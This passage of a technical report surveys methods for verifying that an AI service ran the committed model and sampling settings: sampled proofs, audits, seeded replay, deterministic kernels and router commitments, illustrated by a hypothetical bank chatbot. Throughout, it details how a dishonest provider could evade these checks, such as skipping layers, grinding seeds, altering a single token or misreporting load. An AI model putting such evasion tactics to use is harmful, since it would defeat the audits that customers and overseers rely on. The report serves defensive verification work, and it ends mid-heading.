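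An honest provider can still fail these checks if its software breaks the rounding contract. PyTorch, a widely used library for running models, by default lets some matrix products keep partial sums in 16 bits. For Qwen3-0.6B, this pushed 2,268 of 3,024 rows in two kinds of product outside the tolerance, by a factor of up to 31. Switching to the required arithmetic reduced throughput by 1.2% to 2.7%.

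Song also found a loophole in checking blocks separately. Any matrix multiplied by zero gives zero, so a provider could skip a layer, record zeros for it and pass the checks on its matrix products. Skipping every other layer saved 38% of the work, yet only about 0.01% of the computation counted as wrong. The revised design counts a block as bad if anything it depends on, up to three steps back, is bad.

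### Why 105 samples are enough

Suppose that bad blocks account for a share σ of the computing cost. Each random draw selects blocks in proportion to their cost, so it misses the bad ones with probability 1 − σ. The chance that k independent draws all miss is (1 − σ)^k, and the chance of detection is therefore

1 − (1 − σ)^k

At σ = 0.5, ten draws detect the problem 99.9% of the time. That isn't enough if the provider can keep changing the salt until it gets a favorable selection. Song therefore allows for 2^64 attempts over the lifetime of the service, which would take 585 years at a billion attempts per second. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is no more than the number of attempts times the chance for each. With 105 draws, this is

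2^64 × 0.5^105 = 2^64 × 2^−105 = 2^−41

or about one in 2.2 trillion. The target for the whole proof is 2^−40, and Song reserves half of it for unlucky sampling and half for other ways the proof could fail. With 104 draws, sampling alone could use up the entire target.

The proof makes 105 draws from each of three pools, or 315 in total. The pools are the computation on the input, the computation that generates the answer, and the choice of each token. Separate pools are necessary because generating a 500-token answer to a 10,000-token prompt takes only about 5% of the total computation. With a single pool, a provider could generate the whole answer with a cheaper model and stay well below the 50% threshold.

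If an outside party supplies the random seed after the commitment, the provider can't search for a good selection in private. In this mode, Song uses 51 draws per pool, which keeps the chance of a successful cheat at about one in a million over a billion attempts.

### What the thresholds and exclusions allow

By default, the guarantee applies only if at least half of the computation in a pool, or half of the tokens, is wrong. A provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response, and the guarantee would not cover it. Song chose this threshold because the most likely cheats affect far more than half. Sending a request to a cheaper model, for example, makes nearly every block bad.

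Sampling also provides some protection below the threshold, because a single bad block in the sample makes the proof fail. If 10% of one pool is bad, 105 draws miss every bad block only about once in 64,000 attempts. This would expose a provider that tried once, but a determined cheat could make 64,000 attempts. If 1% is bad, the first attempt has a 35% chance of passing.

Lower thresholds require more samples, and the proving cost grows roughly in proportion.

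| Threshold | Draws per pool | Total draws | Approximate proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 | 1× |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 2× |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3× |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6× |

Checking more samples doesn't help detect shortcuts that change the output by less than rounding error. In a long conversation, for example, a provider can ignore earlier tokens that barely affect the answer. Song estimated that this could save at most 12–15% of the computation with Qwen3-4B at 4,096 tokens and 52–55% at 32,768, assuming the provider knew in advance which tokens to ignore. Recording one extra number for each attention calculation reduced the maximum saving at 32,768 tokens to 33–37%.

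Song also leaves out an attack that replaces the prompt's intermediate results with zeros in all but the first few layers. In an 80-layer model, this could save about 70% of the work of reading the prompt while only about 4% counted as wrong. Song considers the attack too contrived for a provider that only wants to save money, and hasn't measured how much it would damage the answers. An auditor who suspects deliberate evasion should take it more seriously, because the design is public.

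The proof also doesn't cover external classifiers or the accuracy of tool outputs. BankGPT could therefore look up the wrong interest rate, use it to calculate an unaffordable mortgage, and still supply a valid proof.

### Proving times and model sizes

The numbers in the model names below are parameter counts in billions. Each "complete response" proof covers everything from the hidden prompt to the visible answer.

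| Model | What was proved | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Complete response, 315 draws | 3,878 seconds | 12.0 seconds |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Complete response, 153 draws and an outside seed | 570 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| Qwen3-4B | Complete response, 6 draws | 273 seconds | 7.2 seconds |
| Qwen3-30B | Some matrix products, not tied to the response | 1.5 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

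The 315-draw proof ran on a consumer graphics card and covered 152 tokens, only ten of them in the visible answer. It took about 1,000 times as long as generating the response, and checked only one step back for skipped work instead of the intended three. The 153-draw proof ran on a more powerful card and took about 103 times as long as generating the response. The software also handled a larger model, Qwen3-4B, but that run used six draws, few enough that a cheat could find a favorable selection within a few dozen attempts.

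Proving a response takes 103 times the original computation, so proving one response in a hundred roughly doubles the provider's computing. Song therefore suggests committing to every response but proving at most 1% of them. Recording the traces also reduced throughput, by 53% to 85% in an early version. A later version, tested on Qwen3-4B, reduced it by about 1% for a single short request and 13% for eight long ones.

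Providers don't normally publish the sizes of their frontier models, but the open model Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion parameters. That is more than 600 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B, the largest model for which Song proved a complete response with the intended number of draws.

### Proving the whole computation

Other systems prove every step instead of a sample. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports proving 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, with verification taking 1 to 3.7 seconds. A 500-token answer from Gemma 3 would take about six minutes to prove. Distributing the work over several machines raised the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute.

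Solberg's Sable proved 4,096 tokens of a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU for about 6.4 cents. Its proofs don't hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose the weights of a closed model.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which is separate from Song's similarly named system. It hides the weights and works on Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times normal inference. According to Solberg, FlashProve processes about 111 tokens a second on one H100, but by default each proof checks only the most likely next token after a 1,024-token passage. An optional setting checks every token of a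 stored reply by a looser standard.

These speeds come from different hardware and different kinds of proof, so they give only a rough ranking. They show that full proofs are now possible for large models, although proving every response would multiply a provider's computing costs many times.

Full proofs also require an integer version of the model. FlashProve's version differed from the 16-bit original in its most likely token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. An evaluator therefore has to test the integer version, and the provider has to serve it to customers. Otherwise, the proof covers a computation that didn't produce the customer's answer. Song's design avoids this problem by checking the native computation.

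### IMMACULATE: auditing a few requests

If proving every response takes too much computation, an auditor can demand proofs for only a few. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose an auditor that sends requests as an ordinary customer and asks for proof only after receiving the answers.

The provider commits to a high-precision reference version of its model. For every request, it records the scores behind each token choice and returns a commitment to them with the answer. The record takes about one kilobyte per token, and the provider can delete it if nobody requests an audit. For an audited answer, the provider runs the reference model over the same tokens and proves how far the recorded scores differ from the reference scores. Ordinary rounding rarely causes large differences. With Llama 3 70B, the difference exceeded a set threshold for 0.017% of tokens in normal 16-bit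 operation, 1.7% after 8-bit quantization and 11% when the 8-billion-parameter version was substituted.

Guo and colleagues set the cutoff high enough that they expect fewer than one false alarm in 100,000 honest responses. Audits then caught between 42% and 99% of responses from a substituted model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those from a quantized one. Even a 1% detection rate can be enough if the provider cheats often. If it cheats on 10% of requests, each audit has a 0.1% chance of exposing it, and the number of audits needed for 95% confidence is

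ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

Recording the scores reduced throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. Proving an audited response took 400 to 900 times as long as generating it, but this is practical when a service that handles billions of requests audits only 3,000. A program in a protected Intel processor produced the proofs, so the verifier still has to trust Intel's hardware. The GPUs that serve customers don't need special protection. A purely cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust Intel's hardware but would take much more computation.

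The experiments covered substitution and quantization, not changes to system prompts or filters. The method also assumes that the provider can't distinguish the auditor's requests from customers'.

### Routine cheating and a single altered answer

Random audits work well against cheating that saves a little money on each of many responses. Suppose a provider saves one cent per response by substituting a smaller model, an auditor checks one response in 100,000, and each check has a 42% chance of detecting the substitution. Over a million responses, the provider saves $10,000, but the auditor checks about ten of them and has a 98% chance of detecting the substitution at least once. Cheating loses money on average if the penalty for each detection is more than about $2,400.

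*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that accepts a weaker guarantee for each response in return for faster checks. The provider commits to its trace and opens only a few values, along random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The paper recommends the method for repeated audits and for providers that would face a penalty if caught cheating.

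But if BankGPT's operator changes only one reply, the same auditor has about a 0.0004% chance of detecting it, and the profit from one unsuitable mortgage could be far more than a cent. Auditing other replies can't reveal the change. Lim and Yong's prototype also depends on repeated audits for coverage. In a test with Llama-2-70B, it proved three randomly chosen chunks out of 161, as well as the first and last. A single false chunk had a 1.9% chance of being in the sample, and an auditor would need 160 independent audits of the same fault for a 95% chance of sampling it.

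Even a proof for the disputed answer can miss a small change. If the operator replaces one token in a 500-token answer, 105 random draws from its tokens will all miss the change 81% of the time. That token could be the "not" in "you can not afford this mortgage". Song explicitly doesn't guarantee that such changes will be caught.

The customer in this dispute needs the right to choose which answer the bank must prove, and the check must cover every token and layer in that answer. For a model with public weights, CommitLLM's full audit comes close to this, but it allows some discrepancy in the attention computation. The provider could issue receipts for all answers, let an auditor check a random few, and keep the traces long enough for customers to request full checks. The contract would have to treat a refusal or a deleted trace as a failed check. Otherwise, a provider could avoid detection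 by refusing to prove an answer it had altered.

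## Verifying temperature, sampling rules and randomness

BankGPT's operator may be able to get the wording it wants without altering an answer. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the operator can repeat the random draw until the preferred word comes up. Every computation behind that answer is genuine, so an auditor has to check where the random numbers came from, as well as the temperature and the other decoding parameters.

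### From scores to one token

Temperature and truncation are only part of the sampling rule. A typical service turns the model's scores z_i (logits) into one token in five steps.

1. Penalties. The service lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, to reduce repetition. A common rule is z′_i = z_i − a·n_i − b·[n_i > 0], where n_i counts earlier appearances and the bracket equals 1 if there were any and 0 otherwise.
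2. Output constraints. If the customer requires a format, the service removes every token that would break it.
3. Temperature. Each remaining token gets the weight w_i = exp(z′_i / T).
4. Truncation. Top-k or top-p removes the least likely tokens.
5. The random draw. The service picks token i from the remaining set N with probability w_i / Σ_{j∈N} w_j.

Suppose BankGPT has written "This mortgage is" and only three tokens are plausible. With no penalties or truncation, the probabilities at two temperatures are:

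| Next token | Score | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 2 | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| "possibly" | 1 | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| "not" | 0 | 9.0% | 18.6% |

A customer who sees "not" can't tell which temperature the bank used. The word is about twice as likely at T = 2, but it appears in one answer out of eleven at T = 1. Even a tester who knew the exact probabilities at both temperatures would need about 76 such tokens, on average, to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of T = 1 when that is the true setting. Distinguishing T = 1 from T = 1.1 would take about 2,600.

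The order of temperature scaling and truncation also matters. Suppose the bank uses T = 2 and a top-p of 0.9. If it truncates first, using the unscaled probabilities, the first two tokens have a combined probability of 91%, so "not" can never appear. If it applies the temperature first, their combined probability is only 81%, so "not" keeps its 18.6% probability. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) fixes this order and records it with every test run. A manifest should also fix and record the order, because two services with identical settings can otherwise follow different sampling rules.

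### Making the draw repeatable

Many services draw tokens with the Gumbel-max method. For each token, the service converts a random number u_i between 0 and 1 into noise, g_i = −ln(−ln u_i), and picks the token with the highest total

z_i + T·g_i

Over many draws, this gives exactly the probabilities in the table. Suppose the noise for the three tokens is 0.1, 0.4 and 1.6. At T = 1 the totals are 2.1, 1.4 and 1.6, so the service picks "probably". At T = 2 they are 2.2, 1.8 and 3.2, so it picks "not". Someone who knows the noise can tell from this one token which of the two temperatures the service used. For most tokens, however, both temperatures give the same result.

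To make the noise repeatable, the provider can compute it with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key:

u_i = PRF(K, N_c, N_s, t, i)

K is the provider's key, which the provider commits to in the manifest. N_c and N_s are nonces, numbers that the client and the server each choose for one request, and t is the token's position in the answer. An auditor who receives K in confidence can recompute every draw, or the provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the draws are correct without revealing K.

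The key has to stay secret from customers, because a customer who knew it and had a copy of the model could search for a nonce that produces a rare harmful answer. Without the server's nonce, a customer could reuse their own nonce to keep the noise fixed, vary the request, and learn about the model's hidden scores from the changes in its answers.

### Choosing among seeds

If the provider alone chooses the random numbers, it can choose the outcome as well. Suppose BankGPT recommends the bank's own insurance in 5% of its answers to some question. The chance of getting at least one such answer in 20 tries is

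1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

With 100 tries, the chance is 99.4%. If the recommendation depends on a single word, the extra tries take almost no extra computation, because the scores stay the same and only the noise changes. The answer the bank keeps would pass any check of the weights, the temperature and the sampling rule.

A nonce from the client prevents this if the provider has already committed to K and adds no randomness of its own. The provider can't choose a favorable key in advance because it doesn't know which nonces will arrive. Once a nonce arrives, there is only one possible draw. The nonce must come from software that the customer trusts, since a chat app written by the bank could let the bank choose it.

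If the server chooses its nonce after receiving the request, the provider can again influence the randomness. In FlashProve-Next, the server draws N_s for each attempt and returns it at the start of the response. By then the provider has seen the question and N_c, so it could try 20 values of N_s and send the answer it prefers. Each of the 20 answers could have a valid proof, and Song explicitly excludes this search from the guarantee.

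The server could fix this by sending a digest of N_s before it receives the request. The provider could still compute the answer and report a failure if the result was unfavourable, and a single retry would raise the 5% chance to 9.75%. A public record of failed requests, which Song's design includes for other reasons, would help to expose a provider that did this often. The customer also needs a signed record of the exchange. Lim and Yong make this point about audit challenges, where a nonce convinces a third party only with authenticated evidence that the two sides exchanged it.

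### Replaying an answer with the same seed

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check sampling by running the model again. The verifier needs the weights, prompt, answer and random seed. It feeds the prompt and answer through the model together, so it can process all the tokens in parallel, often at three to five times the speed of generating them. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a similar check takes about 1% as much computation as the original inference. However, its formula divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and answer, which gives 1% only if the answer is 99 times as long as the prompt.

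At each position, the verifier adds the known noise to its own scores and finds the token it would have picked. The provider's token then gets the score

δ = (verifier's highest total) − (total for the provider's token)

If the tokens match, δ is zero. In the example with T = 1, a provider that returned "not" instead of "probably" would get a score of δ = 2.1 − 1.6 = 0.5. A token that truncation should have removed gets a fixed maximum score. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs on trusted machines. It sets the threshold so that 1% of honest batches fail.

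Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models, with about a million output tokens per configuration. The table gives results for the hardest of the three, Qwen3-30B-A3B, when the honest runs came from different kinds of GPU. The scores cover only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Weights stored in 4 bits |
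|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A wrong seed is obvious within a paragraph, although 85% of the tokens still match because the model is nearly certain of many of them. The temperature change goes undetected even after 10,000 tokens. In the formula for δ, raising T by 0.1 adds only a tenth of the noise to each total, so a token that wins because of the change would have lost by a small margin at T = 1. With this change, only one token in 10,000 scored above 0.51, whereas rounding differences in an honest run on a different GPU pushed one token in 100 above 0.61.

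When the verifier used the same type of GPU and software setup as the provider, it could detect the temperature change in this model from a few thousand tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, a few thousand tokens were enough even with mixed hardware. An auditor can therefore expect to catch a wrong seed in a single answer, but needs several answers to catch a small change in temperature.

A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for constant monitoring, because an honest provider tested every day would very probably fail at least once within a year. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) measured how often honest replays differ on four models. Only 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens differed, but 41% to 87% of responses contained at least one difference. If any mismatch counted as cheating, almost every honest provider would fail.

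They instead keep a running total of the evidence. In simplified form, it starts at 1, and after each response the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the response contains a suspiciously large mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is an upper bound on how often honest responses do, and λ sets the size of the bet. With q = 0.1 and λ = 2, a suspicious response multiplies the total by 2.8 and any other response multiplies it by 0.8. For an honest provider, the average factor is at most 1, so the total rarely grows large. If the alarm is set at 200 and 40% of responses are suspicious, the total passes that threshold after about 19 responses. With this threshold, the full method keeps the chance of ever accusing an honest provider below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. That limit holds only while the prompts and the serving stack resemble those used for calibration, so a software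 update may require a new calibration.

Replay requires the weights, so for a closed model only an evaluator with confidential access can do it. At temperature zero, sampling has no random noise, so anyone with an open model's weights can check a service without its cooperation. Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services running Llama 3.1 8B this way. Groq's answers were close to the reference, while Cerebras's and DeepInfra's diverged more, probably in part because both used an older chat template and system prompt. The test detected a different configuration but couldn't separate the causes. A dishonest provider could also pass this test by serving the proper model only when a customer asks for temperature zero.

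According to the summary of *DiFR* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, shared seeds also let a verifier check any logged request after the fact. The mortgage customer could use this check if the bank had kept the seed.

### Why identical requests give different answers

A model's token scores depend on the order in which a GPU adds numbers, because the GPU rounds the results. That order changes with batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, because the server's software picks different kernels for different batch sizes. In a test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs at temperature zero.

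The differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) gives an example with the text "Two-thirds of the remainder are to". The reference run continued with "her", which was ahead by 0.25. When the same model ran with a different batch shape, the top two tokens tied and it continued with "family", so from then on the two runs were continuing different texts.

On hosted services, the effect can be much larger, or the provider may ignore the seed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a test in which researchers sent identical requests with the same seed to a model behind another company's API. None of the four comparisons matched, whereas all 34 calls matched on a server the researchers controlled. Four is a tiny sample, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the service had silently discarded the seed.

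### Deterministic kernels or a tolerance

A provider can remove the variation by using batch-invariant kernels, which give a request the same result whatever else is in the batch. Two popular inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, offer modes built on such kernels, but these modes greatly reduce throughput. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request in a batch needed determinism, throughput for the whole batch fell by 56%.

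Newer designs have much less overhead. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) keep fast kernels and hold the batch shape constant instead. *CoRun*'s throughput was 15% to 324% higher than batch-invariant inference. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) holds constant only the few values that make the engine choose a different kernel when the batch changes.

| Approach | Measured cost | Remaining problem |
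|---|---|---|
| Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang | 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal latency per token, according to Xin and colleagues | Some differences remain |
| Fixed batch shape | 5.4% to 6.9% more latency in vLLM, according to *BlockLock* | The auditor has to reproduce the same shape |
| Fixed kernel choices | 4% to 17% more latency when tuned for the load, according to Xin and colleagues | The auditor needs the same kernels and settings |
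| Tolerance for small differences | No change to serving | A provider can alter close choices unnoticed |

These tests used different models and workloads, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

Batch invariance alone also doesn't guarantee an exact replay. *Vosti* (2026) reports that both engines' deterministic modes still gave different scores when the researchers varied other conditions. One was whether the engine generated tokens one at a time, as in the original run, or processed them in parallel, as in a fast replay. *Vosti*'s system is designed to handle such cases. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes and both engines' normal modes.

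A verifier that allows a tolerance has to decide how large a difference to accept. In *Vega-Fafnir*'s calibration data, a noise bound of 0.375 covered 99% of positions, but covering every position required a bound of 1.375. If a verifier accepted any score gap up to 1.375 at T = 1, a provider could substitute a token with only a quarter of the best token's probability.

Tolerances are the practical choice for comparing providers with different hardware and for detecting cheating that affects many answers. Exact replay is much better for a dispute over one answer, because a single mismatch is then evidence. At the latest prices, a bank could reasonably generate mortgage advice deterministically and leave casual questions on ordinary servers. The bank would have to commit to the kernels and GPU type as well as the seed rule.

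### FlashProve-Next's keyed sampling

Song's design proves that a token was sampled correctly without giving the verifier the weights or the key. Ordinary Gumbel-max sampling would take a lot of computation to prove, because it needs a noise value for every token in the vocabulary, and top-p normally requires sorting all the tokens. Song replaces Gumbel-max with a rule that gives the same probabilities apart from small rounding effects.

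1. The service converts the scores into whole-number weights at the committed temperature.
2. It finds the weight threshold that satisfies top-p, without sorting, and keeps every token at or above it.
3. It divides the vocabulary into buckets of 32 tokens and adds up the weights in each.
4. It draws one keyed noise value per bucket and picks the bucket with the highest ln(weight) + noise.
5. A further keyed number picks a token within that bucket, in proportion to its weight.

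In the earlier example, suppose one bucket holds "probably" and "possibly" and another holds "not". At T = 1, the service picks the first bucket 91% of the time and then picks "probably" from it 73% of the time, which gives "probably" the required 66.5%. The 151,936 tokens in the Qwen3 vocabulary are grouped into 4,748 buckets, and one call to the pseudorandom function covers 16 buckets. Checking each token therefore takes 298 calls, 297 for the buckets and one for the choice within the selected bucket.

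The proof recomputes the scores with a bound on the rounding error and accepts any token that an honest engine could have picked within that bound. A provider that holds the key can exploit this band. Song estimates that it can raise a token's probability from π to at most about

(1 + 2δ)π + δπ_b

where π_b is the probability of the token's bucket and δ the width of the band. Take a token with a probability of 1% in a bucket with 10%. If the engine computes its scores in 16 bits, δ can reach 0.24 at T = 1, and the provider could raise the 1% to 3.9%. With 32-bit scores, δ is about 0.0025 and the limit is 1.03%, so Song requires 32-bit scores. The band widens at lower temperatures, to about 0.01 at T = 0.2.

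The rule reduced generation speed by 3.8% to 7.2% in tests with a small model. The first version doesn't support top-k, which matters for audits of models that normally use it. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) lists Qwen3's recommended settings as a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20. An evaluator who tested Qwen3 with those settings would have used a different sampling rule from the one this system proves.

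### Tests without the seed or the weights

Most customers see only the model's answers, but they can still learn about its sampling settings by sending the same prompt many times. To estimate top-k, a tester can use a prompt with many almost equally likely continuations, such as a request for a random number. If only 40 different tokens appear, k is probably 40. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) used such prompts to estimate k and p. It notes that a combination of temperature and top-p is harder to identify, because the tester no longer knows the distribution that top-p truncated.

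Temperature is easy to estimate if the API returns probabilities both before and after applying it. Temperature T divides the gap between two tokens' log-probabilities by T, so dividing the original gap by the new one gives T. With probabilities from GPT-2, *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) estimated a temperature of 0.85 as 0.857, and about 10,000 queries were enough for an estimate.

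Without those probabilities or a copy of the model, a customer cannot determine the temperature from any number of samples. The output probabilities depend only on the scores divided by the temperature, z/T, so a model with scores of 2, 1 and 0 at T = 2 behaves the same as one with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 at T = 1. If a customer notices that answers have become more varied, the cause could be a new temperature, a new system prompt or new weights.

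A dishonest provider can also make two changes whose effects cancel out. Karvonen and colleagues stored a model's weights in 4 bits, which made its output less predictable, and then lowered the temperature to compensate. A test based on the average probability of the returned tokens detected this little better than chance, while replay with the seed still detected it. Statistical tests also miss seed selection when the provider uses it on only a few customers, since the other answers follow the expected distribution. These tests can still detect large changes with little computation.

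### Settings the customer chooses and hidden defaults

Even when a customer specifies a temperature, the provider may not use it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) identified 33 hosted models that reject or ignore the temperature setting and another 25 that accept no seed. According to *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 series accept only a temperature of 1. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 rejected both temperature and top-p, so the paper's experiments used the provider's defaults.

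If a service silently ignores a setting instead of returning an error, the customer is left with a false record. An evaluator might then report results "at temperature zero" that were sampled at some other temperature. Even if the temperature is fixed at 1, the provider could still apply a hidden top-p or penalty, so the customer wouldn't know the whole sampling rule.

The provider should commit to the value of each default setting, including any truncation or penalty that customers can't see. For settings that customers control, it can commit only to the permitted range and to a rule for values outside it, which should be to reject them with an error. The signed record of each response should list both the value requested and the value used. If BankGPT's evaluator tested temperatures from 0 to 1 and a customer's software requested 1.5, the record would show that the answer fell outside the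 audited range.

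## Routers, fallbacks and speculative decoding

The bank behind BankGPT could commit to two models, a large one and a cheaper one, and serve exactly those weights. If the evaluator tested only the large model, customers routed to the cheaper one would get answers from an unaudited model, even though the bank had kept every weight commitment. A proof of which weights produced an answer would still be valid, because it would correctly identify the cheaper model. An audit of the product therefore has to cover the router as well as the models.

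### How services choose a model

Many services route prompts by difficulty and price. The catalog page for Microsoft's *model-router* describes a language model trained to pick another model for each prompt. Microsoft says the default mode picks the cheapest model whose expected quality on the prompt is within about 1% to 2% of the best. A cost-saving mode widens this range to about 5% to 6%, and a quality mode ignores cost. If the chosen model is unavailable, the router sends the request to the next most suitable one. Two models of nearly equal quality can still refuse different requests, so an evaluator can't treat them as interchangeable.

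The router's version number doesn't identify the models behind it. Version 2025-11-18 started with 18 models, and Microsoft said at the time that each version's set was fixed. Microsoft now adds models to that version without changing the identifier, and by late 2026 the catalog listed 43, the newest dated October 26, 2026. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) reports that an August update removed four models and added several others, and that customers on default settings received the change without redeploying. Customers can instead select a subset of models. The router then uses only that subset, even when a model fails, and new models are excluded until the customer adds them.

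Other routers respond to load. GitHub's *Copilot CLI auto model selection routes based on task* (2026) describes one for a programming assistant. The router assesses each model's current availability and reliability before the difficulty of the task, so the same question could go to different models at different times.

Which model answers a request can also depend on the customer's account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that free users get GPT-5.6 Luna, while most paying users can choose GPT-6. Subscribers on the $200 plan who reach their weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro automatically continue with a GPT-5.6 model. For developers, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that the model behind an alias can change and depends on the access OpenAI has approved. An evaluator with special access could therefore request the same model name as an ordinary customer but test a different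 model.

Some services also switch models for safety. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, on a system that OpenAI began testing in September 2025. The system could send individual messages to a different model when the topic was sensitive or emotional.

### Anthropic's safety fallback

Anthropic's recent models have classifiers that can decline a request, and its apps then pass the request to a less capable model by default. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives the example of Opus 5.5, which falls back to Opus 5 for certain biology requests and to Opus 4.8 for certain cybersecurity requests. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text on a web page can change which model answers. Anthropic is also using signals about an account's trustworthiness. The apps label each fallback answer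 with the model that wrote it and keep using that model until the user switches back.

Fallback is off by default in the API. Developers who turn it on can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose one according to the type of risk, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains. Anthropic doesn't publish its choices for each model, but every response names the model that answered and lists the attempts. Only a classifier's refusal triggers the fallback, so the API returns an error if the requested model is overloaded.

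Two details of this design affect an audit. If a classifier interrupts a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the partial text, so one answer can come from two models. If the answer isn't streamed, the fallback model starts over without the partial text. For about an hour after a fallback, the API also sends requests in that conversation directly to the fallback model. Anthropic doesn't guarantee this routing, so the same follow-up question could reach either model.

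An evaluator who ignores the labels could publish a score for Fable 5 that partly describes Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks*, a guide to its evaluation tool Inspect, says that Inspect records which model served each generation. Evaluators should also report whether fallback was on. With fallback off, they measure how often Fable 5 refuses, but a customer with fallback on may get an answer from Opus 4.8 to a request that Fable 5 refuses.

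### When a 1% failure rate becomes 1.4%

Suppose BankGPT's large model failed 1% of the evaluator's tests, and the untested cheaper model would have failed 5%. If the router sends a random tenth of requests to the cheaper model, the product's failure rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%

Customers therefore get 40% more failures than the evaluator reported. An auditor who sees only the answers would need about 4,300 random requests for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If each response includes the name of the model that produced it, the auditor can judge the cheaper model's answers separately, and about 100 of them give a similar chance of detection.

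The product's failure rate also depends on which requests the cheaper model gets. Suppose a fifth of requests are hard, and the cheaper model fails 17% of those and 2% of the easy ones, which averages 5%. The large model fails 1% of both kinds. If the router sends a tenth of all requests to the cheaper model, the product's failure rate is 1.1% when those requests are all easy and 2.6% when they are all hard. The cheaper model's share of traffic is the same in both cases, so committing to that share isn't enough.

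### What to commit

| What to bind | What the provider commits or records | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible models | A manifest root for each model, including every fallback | The provider adds an untested model under the same version number |
| Routing rule or router model | Its code, weights, mode, thresholds and order of fallbacks | The provider sends more requests to the cheapest model |
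| The router's inputs | A list of permitted inputs, and their values for each request | The provider invents a reason for using the cheaper model |
| Model identifier on each response | The manifest root of the model that answered, signed with the response | Nobody can tell which evaluation applies |

Each eligible model may have its own template, sampling settings and filters, so each needs its own manifest, and a response should carry a manifest root rather than a model name as its identifier. When two models contribute to one answer, the record should identify both and mark where the second took over. Microsoft and Anthropic provide a response field that names the model, which is a good start, but only response binding can confirm that the named model produced the response.

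The list of inputs should include everything that can influence the router's choice, such as the customer's plan, an earlier fallback in the conversation and whether the answer is streamed. If the bank commits to the router's weights and records these inputs, an auditor can rerun the router and check that it makes the same choice.

### Why load is hard to bind

Rerunning the router doesn't help if its decision depended on load. The provider measures the load on its own machines, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement later. If BankGPT's rule is to use the cheaper model whenever the large model's machines are more than 90% busy, a bank that wants to save money can falsely report 91%. It can also run too few machines, so that the load really does exceed 90%. A signed record of each reading would stop the bank from changing the reading afterward, but it wouldn't prevent either trick. Protected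 hardware could attest to how busy one machine was, but not to whether the bank should have switched on more of them.

It is easier to make the audit's conclusion independent of the load. The bank could return an error when the large model is overloaded, as Anthropic's API does, although customers may prefer a weaker answer to none. It could also cap the cheaper model's share of traffic. If the cheaper model gets a random share s of the requests, the failure rate in the example is

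1% + 4% × s

so a cap of 5% keeps the rate at or below 1.2%. The cap should apply to each hour as well as each month, or the bank could use up the whole monthly allowance in one bad afternoon. Monitors could estimate the share from signed model identifiers.

The most reliable solution is to test every eligible model on every kind of request the router could send it. If all of them meet the limit, any mixture does too, and the load reading no longer matters. Testing 43 models this way takes a lot of work, which is a good reason to choose a small subset.

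### Tests that reach a different model

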